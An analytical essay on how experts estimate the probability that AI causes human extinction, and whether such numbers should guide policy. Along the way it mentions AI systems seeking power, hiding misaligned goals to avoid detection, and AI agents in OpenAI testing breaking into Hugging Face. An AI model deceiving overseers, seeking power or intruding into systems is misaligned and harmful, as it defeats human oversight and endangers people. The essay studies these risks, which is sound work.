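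Averages also vary greatly with the group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on existential risk are presumably more worried than most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers in an open-ended survey named a threat to human existence as their main worry. More named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. This is consistent with the median of 10%, since a person can think extinction 10% likely and worry more about what AI is doing now, but it suggests that many researchers seldom think about extinction until they are asked to estimate its probability.

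Other panels asked about different events. MIT researchers consulted 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a question about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, according to a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. That event is broader than extinction, but it excludes a future in which everyone survives but is disempowered. The panel also expected very capable machines later than AI Impacts' respondents did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

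Well-known individuals differ more than any of these groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Yudkowsky, who declined to name a number in 2008, at above 95%. Its 46% figure for Paul Christiano was for a much broader event than extinction, so not all of the spread is real disagreement.

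Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from preserving themselves and gaining resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading the arguments made people worry, or because people who were already worried were more likely to read them. The 2022 tournament gives some support to the second explanation, since months of argument there hardly changed anyone's estimate.

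### Carlsmith's six steps

A model shows its reasoning, which a survey answer does not. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

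| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
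| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the steps, but small changes to them would be enough. If the third and fifth steps each went from 40% to 57%, for example, the total would be 10.4%.

Other people have put their own probabilities on the same six steps. Superforecasters from the company Good Judgment estimated the total risk at about 1%. Among the report's reviewers, David Thorstad's estimate was about one in five million, while that of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was at least 77%. The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of almost four million, even though they used the same six steps.

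### Too many steps, or too few

Soares objected that the method itself pushes the answer down. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". An author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and giving each a modest probability. His main example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump passed all six.

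One cause of the fallacy is reluctance to assign probabilities as high as 95% or 99%. If a step has an 80% chance and an author splits it into two equal parts, each part should get about 89%. An author who gives both parts 80% because that figure feels comfortable lowers the step's probability to 64% without learning anything new. Authors may also forget that an event can happen by a route that skips some of the stages.

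The more serious cause is failing to take earlier steps into account. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance at every stage. Before the race each stage looks like 50%, and six of them multiply to 1.6%. The correct figure is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 27%.

A candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong, so their chance of passing the second is 82%, and after five passes their chance of passing the sixth is 90%.

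Carlsmith defined each of his probabilities as conditional on the earlier steps, so the criticism applies to him only if he failed to imagine those conditions fully. His fifth step is hard to estimate because he had to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world would be alarmed and might act quickly, which lowers the probability. But their safeguards would also have just failed, which raises it, and nobody has data on which effect is larger.

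The opposite error is to leave out steps that a disaster requires. Someone might argue that people will build an AI more capable than themselves, that its goals will differ from theirs, and that everyone will therefore die. If the first two claims have a 90% chance each, the conclusion seems 81% likely. But the AI must also get an opportunity to act, and then overcome whatever people do to stop it. If those two steps have a 50% chance each, the chance of disaster is about 20%.

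An author can also apply the multiple-stage method to the opposite outcome. If survival requires six successes with a 50% chance each, humanity has a 1.6% chance of surviving, but if extinction requires six failures with a 50% chance each, the chance of surviving is 98.4%. Before multiplying, an author has to justify the assumption that one outcome, rather than the other, requires every stage to go a certain way.

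Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, made such a choice in "Against 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'" (2025). He argued that things must go wrong at five separate points before AI kills or disempowers everyone:

| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not happen to align it | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods of alignment fail as well | 30% |
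| No near miss leads people to shut it down | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| **All five** | **2.6%** |

Adelstein pointed out that even a 90% chance at every point would give only 59%, far from the certainty in the book's title. This is correct, and a good answer to anyone who claims near certainty on the basis of five separate steps. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably deny that the steps are separate, since they think one fact, that nobody understands how to give an AI chosen goals, makes the second and third go wrong together. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than Adelstein hoped, so more sophisticated methods are also more likely to fail. An AI with the wrong goals may also hide them and avoid near misses. Raising the third and fourth figures to 60% each would triple Adelstein's total to 7.8%.

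### 18.7% or 1.6%

All of these models give each step a single number. Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this hides how uncertain the numbers are, which he considered the most important feature of the problem. He wrote the essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone built artificial general intelligence, and offered prizes for arguments that would change that estimate.

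Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question and surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves experts at least to some degree. Their average answers were:

| Step, given that people have built AGI and the earlier steps have happened | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
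| Nobody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets conditions that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers practically everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Answer to a direct question about catastrophe** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The last two rows are a small test of the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the steps gave a total about a fifth lower than the direct answer for the whole group, and about a quarter lower for the experts. Yudkowsky predicted an effect in this direction, though it is mild with six steps. Part of it may come from multiplying group averages, because people who gave high answers to one step may have given high answers to the others.

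Bates then borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. He randomly picked one person's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. He reported the geometric mean of the results, about 1.6%, as his best estimate.

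Low results are common because one low answer is enough to produce them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and answering 100% for the last step leaves the total unchanged. Bates is right about this, and right that readers can't see it from a single figure like 18.7%.

But the drop to 1.6% comes from using a different average, because his simulations could not have lowered the mean. When each step is drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from small random variation. The 5,000 results should therefore average about 18.7%, and Bates confirms that their simple mean was close to the Future Fund's estimate.

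An example with two steps makes the difference clear. Suppose the chance of each step is either 90% or 1%, and you think the two equally likely. The four possible worlds have risks of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%:

| Average of the four | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20.7% |
| Median | 0.9% |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) | 0.9% |

Now imagine 1,000 planets, with 250 in each kind of world. About 207 of them will suffer a catastrophe, almost all among the 250 with a risk of 81%. If you don't know which kind of planet you live on, your credence in a catastrophe should be the mean risk, 20.7%. An insurer also needs this mean rather than the typical planet's risk. Most planets have a risk below 1%, but you would lose heavily if you charged 90 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens.

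The geometric mean can also give probabilities of catastrophe and survival that don't add up to 100%. In the same example, the chances of survival are 19%, 99.1%, 99.1% and 99.99%, and their geometric mean is 65.7%. The geometric mean for catastrophe is 0.9%, which leaves a third of the probability unassigned.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the smallest numbers. A single result of 0% would make the geometric mean of all 5,000 results zero. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1%, reasonably assuming that people who said 0% meant "almost certainly not". But he could equally have changed them to one in a million. If a tenth of the simulations contained one such answer, using one in a million instead of 1% would cut the geometric mean to two-fifths of its value and hardly affect the ordinary mean.

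Something close to his method has a better defence. People who combine several forecasters' opinions about one event often take the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. Jaime Sevilla, who studies AI forecasting, recommended this method in 2021, partly because it had done well on questions with known answers. It also passes the coherence test, since the combined probabilities of an event and its opposite always add to 100%.

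This defence requires Bates to treat the survey answers as opinions to combine, but he describes the simulations as possible worlds, one of which is ours. If that description is right, the mean is the right credence. A lower figure may be a fair summary of opinions, but then the share of simulations below 3% is not the probability that we live in a low-risk world. Bates partly anticipates the problem, conceding that the mean and median are both higher than 1.6% and that readers could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

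### When separate routes give the same number

Carlsmith's revised figure of just over 10% and the researchers' median of 10% are estimates of different risks, so the first does not confirm the second. Carlsmith was estimating the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. The researchers were estimating the risk from AI of any kind, including misuse, with no time limit. Anyone who held both figures would have to think that misuse and everything after 2070 added almost nothing to the risk.

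Agreement is also weak evidence unless the estimates are independent. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect published human opinion and developers' training choices, so 241 similar answers add very little to the evidence already in the training data.

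The same problem applies to people, though they copy one another less exactly. The Good Judgment superforecasters and the reviewers were responding to Carlsmith's report. Bates took his steps from it and recruited respondents from a community that had discussed it at length. Someone who has seen "5%" or "10%" in print is also likely to treat it as a sensible starting point. And every probability in these models is a judgement, so a model is partly a survey with more questions and fewer respondents.

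Disagreement can be more useful, because a model at least shows which steps people disagree on. Bates's experts reached 29.6% and the whole group 18.7%. About three-fifths of the gap (measured in logarithms, so that the steps add up) comes from a single step, whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower everyone. Bates overstates that step's share as almost all of the gap, but no other step matters nearly as much. The two groups almost agree that aligned systems will be harder to build. The best way for researchers to bring the estimates together would be to look for evidence on whether people could contain an AI that had already begun to misbehave.

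## Whether such numbers should guide decisions

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his figure and says that politicians in Washington and Sacramento were rushing to put new limits on the industry. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist who wants governments to license the largest training runs, puts the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he called this an intuitive assessment, not the result of a formal model. A licensing requirement would bind companies that don't share his intuition, so it matters whether a government should act on it.

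### What a government has to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI should not guide policy. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of such a probability with past cases, theory or personal judgement, and they reject all three.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate may vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, and they can tolerate that variation. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have suggested counting animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

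A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level machine would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but this doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of the machine.

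The only remaining basis for a probability is judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't think a forecaster's track record can make such a judgement trustworthy, but the earlier calculation on detecting skill supports this view only for very small probabilities.

The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because listeners can ignore the odds. A government that restricts people because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to them, and it can't do so if the forecaster can't. A ban on releasing AI models openly would take something away from people who benefit from such models, because of a danger those people may not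 believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using the same forecasts for their own decisions.

Their conclusion depends on this principle as much as on the poor quality of the estimates, and the principle may apply to both sides. A company that builds a possibly lethal system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who could reasonably reject the belief that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Anyone who thinks endangering people requires as much justification as restricting them will divide that burden differently, and a better forecast would not settle the disagreement.

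### Numbers that other people can check

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. She argued that stating a probability puts the forecaster's reputation at stake. If the record shows that a forecaster has repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improves, others can give less weight to that forecaster's dismissals of AI as hype.

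Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. On 9 February 2022 Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia will not invade Ukraine". Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, and they raised it to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone could follow the forecast as it changed and score it afterwards, while readers of the press had to weigh one confident article against another.

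She also imagines two people, one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They agree that a huge cyberattack by AI would make them more worried. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance, and would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000 if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a person's credence today must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences she might hold later. A 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 therefore requires a credence of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated one in a million. The slip rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

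Forecasters can be held accountable in this way only on questions whose answers become known. For that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs. Unlike Hickman, they doubt that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. The evidence so far supports their view, since forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

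One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made the simpler objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. They promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but it is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they would need to justify it by the standards they apply to others.

### "Therefore, it'll be fine"

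Scott Alexander calls the worst version of this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he defines it as the step from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "Therefore, it'll be fine." He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that "we should take the plunge".

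Alexander argues that having no idea what will happen is not reassuring, and gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. He then suggests that a better argument behind Cowen's might be that things that could kill everyone hardly ever do, so we should assume that AI won't. But the answer depends on what one counts. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. By Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one has disappeared every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

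If extinction is counted as one of a hundred equally likely outcomes, its probability is 1%. By that method, the estimated danger from the aliens on the starship falls every time someone thinks of another harmless reason for their visit.

A better argument for Cowen is that nobody can foresee the results of holding AI back either. That is true, but someone equally ignorant about both options has no reason to prefer either, so Cowen would still have to give a reason for going ahead with AI.

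People can also call the risk unknowable without committing the fallacy. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses 10% as guesswork and says that nobody can quantify the risk, but adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. This rules out a probability of zero, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, but policymakers must still decide how much to spend on a danger of unknown size.

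### Choices that need no single number

Sometimes a policymaker can decide without knowing exactly how likely a disaster is. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000. If the probability of the disaster is p, the precaution saves 0.5 × p × 1,000, or 500p, on average. This is more than the precaution costs whenever p is above 0.2%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both buy the precaution, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

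The general rule is that a measure pays if

p > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss).

A more expensive measure brings the disagreement back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors proposed in July 2026 to slow the arrival of superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of them as wanting the development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, nine years' delay is a heavy cost. Suppose it comes to 50 units and the delay also halves the risk. It then pays only if p is above 10%:

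| Probability of the disaster | Net gain from the measure costing 1 | Net gain from the measure costing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | −0.4 | −49.4 |
| 1% | +4 | −45 |
| 10% | +49 | 0 |
| 20% | +99 | +50 |

The first row uses the sceptics' estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the last row uses the concerned group's, both from the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project. With these invented costs, the sceptics would narrowly reject even the cheap precaution. The median AI researcher's estimate, 10%, would be exactly the break-even point for the delay.

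This calculation also requires a guess about how much difference a policy would make. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a headline figure for doom doesn't show this. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Astronomers avoid the problem by estimating the risk without any human response. This hardly makes sense for AI, because people create the risk, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

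A decision about AI safety depends on how much it would change the probability of doom, and one can estimate that difference directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, given the current effort on safety. He says the chance would be 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. He also thinks that an excellent alignment team with plenty of time would make doom 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team in a hurry. If doom counts as a loss of 1,000 units, that reduction is worth 200 units, so a company should pay a great deal for the better team. These estimates are still one person's guesses.

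A safety measure may also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Suppose such a limit has a 60% chance of halving the risk of disaster and a 40% chance of increasing it by half. On average, it removes only a tenth of the risk. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and the limit itself does 50, the limit is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 50% likely. If the limit is as likely to backfire as to work, no probability of disaster can justify it.

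Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help however dangerous AI turns out to be, such as whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting, early-warning systems and more technical staff in government. Most people who worry about extinction would support these too. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and open releases of AI models, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only to someone who thinks such an AI is unlikely, so it depends on a rough probability even though they don't state one.

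### Paying to find out

*AI as Normal Technology* also classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already settled, so the real chance was either 0 or 100%, and further observations showed which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now would reveal whether it will happen.

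AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. The objection is right when a decision can't wait, because a 2% chance that comes from not knowing an orbit justifies the same precautions as a 2% chance that comes from dice. But if the decision can wait, the source of the probability matters, because investigating first may take fewer resources.

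Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is real, and that if it is real, a disaster costing 1,000 units is 50% likely. The overall probability of disaster is then 5%. A measure that costs 50 units and halves the risk would save 25 units on average, so adopting it now would be a mistake. If research first showed that the danger was real, the measure would save 250 units, a net gain of 200. The research has a 10% chance of showing this, so it is worth up to 20 units, even though it would probably find no danger.

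This works only if the answer comes while the measure can still help. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and is glad people are researching them, but he expects AI to transform the world over decades. Their disagreement over dates may therefore affect policy more than their disagreement over the eventual risk.

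In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case with less emphasis on probabilities. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was a normal technology and, by their account, decided it was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argued that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm does, especially if it restricts people who did not cause the danger. They would rather see governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

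Their main reason is that openly available models are only months behind the most advanced ones, so restrictions would keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands for only months. This is a claim about the share of the risk that a restriction removes, and it would hold whatever the probability of disaster. A 50-unit restriction that removed only 5% of the risk would break even only if disaster were certain. The argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because if the danger comes from the most advanced system itself, that system may do its damage before any open model catches up.

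Other critics would rather examine how a disaster would happen than estimate its overall probability. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* appeared after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the website Hugging Face. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that AI could not cause extinction with nuclear weapons because there are too few warheads, but might do so by secretly producing greenhouse gases. The article asks why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret couldn't make more warheads. This is a good question that no one would have thought of from looking at a percentage. But governments still need to estimate how likely each route to disaster is, because they can't guard against all of them equally.

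The same article points out that a nuclear war set off by AI would be unthinkable even if some people survived it. In 2022, the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction. A precaution against both may therefore pass the break-even test by reducing the risk of the lesser disaster alone.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

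The break-even test stops working if the possible loss is large enough. With a loss of 1,000 units, the cheap precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 0.2%. If extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would ever have been born, someone might put the loss at 10²⁰ units, which lowers the threshold to two chances in 10²⁰. Almost any credence is higher than that, so the decision depends almost entirely on the size of the loss.

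Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration of this in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a vast number of people. Suppose you give his story only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. If he threatens 10²⁰⁰ people, the expected loss from refusing is still 10¹⁰⁰ lives, which far outweighs five dollars. Lowering your credence doesn't help for long, because he can add zeros to his threat faster than you can find reasons to doubt him. Yudkowsky was sure that nobody should pay, but did not know which step of the calculation was wrong.

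Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an answer in a 2011 post called "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally". A donor has some idea of how much good charities usually do before she reads any calculation about a particular one. She should combine the two, and trust the calculation less the rougher it is. Suppose she thinks that the true effects of charities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A calculation then puts one charity's effect at X, with a standard error of s. If the errors also follow a bell curve, her best estimate is

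X / (1 + s²).

Wilder claims usually come with larger errors. If the error is as large as the claim itself, the mugger becomes less persuasive as he raises his threat, because a claimed effect of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claimed effect of 10 to 0.1, and a claimed effect of 100 to 0.01.

This argument explains well why donors should distrust rough calculations with huge results, but it doesn't solve the mugging because its bell curve assumes too much. Under a bell curve, the chance that a charity is at least ten standard deviations better than average is less than one in 10²³. A donor who adopts this assumption has almost ruled out enormous effects before looking at the evidence, and would dismiss a true claim about a vaccine against a coming plague along with the mugger's claim. If she thinks that a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest, the formula changes and she should discount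 large claims less.

In May 2012, in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", Karnofsky advised against giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. He thought its picture of the future required many particular things to be true at once, and he rejected the idea that a tiny chance of preventing extinction was enough to justify a donation. By 2016 he had become much more worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, the funder he helped run, gave the institute $500,000 that year.

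Yudkowsky agreed with him about tiny chances. In "Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse" (2013), he rejected all arguments that multiply a tiny probability of saving the world by the size of the stakes. He wrote that people shouldn't bother with a project unless they can argue that it has at least a medium probability of a large impact, because some other project ought to offer an equally large impact with a better chance. Critics who accused him of Pascal's wager were therefore attacking an argument he rejected. A better criticism was to ask whether his probability really was medium, as Carl Shulman did that year.

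A project can have a medium probability of success even if each supporter adds only a tiny amount to it. If 10,000 donors together give an institute a 10% chance of success, each donor contributes about one chance in 100,000. Their contributions add up to that 10%, much as votes add up in an election, so the donors are not victims of a Pascal's mugging. If 10,000 people each paid a different mugger, they would almost certainly achieve nothing.

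### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced his institute's new strategy, "Death with Dignity", on LessWrong. Some readers hoped it was a joke because of the date. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that "doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%", with both figures rounded, would earn one point of dignity.

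Doubling the odds always earns one point, but its effect on the chance of survival depends on where one starts:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after one point | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.0001 |

The first and last rows earn the same score, although the first improvement is about 167,000 times more valuable to anyone who wants humanity to survive. So a donor can't use dignity points to decide whether to spend her money on AI or on malaria. The points can help someone who has already chosen AI, because she can judge whether her work roughly doubles humanity's chance even if she has no idea whether that chance is one in 100 or one in a million. They also gave discouraged people something they could achieve, which was a large part of Yudkowsky's purpose.

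The score can mislead even those people if a project might make things worse. A scheme that is equally likely to multiply the odds of survival by 100 or divide them by 100 earns no points, because its average effect on log odds is zero. Yet on average it would raise a one-in-a-million chance of survival to about 50 in a million, and lower a 99% chance to about 75%. When survival is very unlikely, dignity points therefore discourage desperate gambles that would improve humanity's chances. Yudkowsky may have thought this an advantage, because he also warned readers not to treat hopelessness as an excuse for unethical schemes, which he expected to fail.

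In 2013 he told people not to pursue a project without a medium probability of success, but in 2022 he urged them to continue with almost no chance. His reason in 2013 was that a better project would be available. If AI is about to kill everyone, no other project can save the world either, so that reason no longer applies. But this defence holds only if he is right that every project's chance is so low. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% has plenty of better projects to choose from.

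### What regulators and AI companies write down

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any single failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion or less for each hour of flight. They based this figure on accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused around a tenth of those. The regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

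A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 12 times the rate regulators allowed for all of an airliner's systems together.

The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Counting each core at Fukushima separately, the world's power reactors have had about one core melt per 4,000 years of operation, so the industry has missed the benchmark. A numerical limit is useful partly because people can check whether an industry has met it.

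AI companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. A February 2026 Anthropic report concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. OpenAI's safety framework uses the grades "High" and "Critical" for a model's capabilities, not for the likelihood of a disaster.

Readers interpret words for probability, such as "remote," very differently. The American intelligence analyst Richards Heuer reported an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely varying percentages to the same phrases. Fermi and NASA used "remote" for probabilities that differed by a factor of 10,000. European aviation rules use it for failures with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per hour.

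Hubinger's 10% doesn't contradict his employer's "very low", because he was talking about all AI over a decade and the report covers one model. But "very low" is too vague to compare with his 10%. Twenty independent models would carry a total risk of almost 10% if it means 0.5% per model, but only 0.2% if it means one in 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a percentage in these reports would only make a guess look scientific. The aviation limit came from accident records, and engineers can test parts against it, while Anthropic has no comparable record of catastrophes. A company could instead publish an upper bound, such as "less than one in 1,000 for this model", along with its reasons. Critics could dispute the reasons, and readers could add up the bounds for successive models and judge whether the total justified a given precaution.
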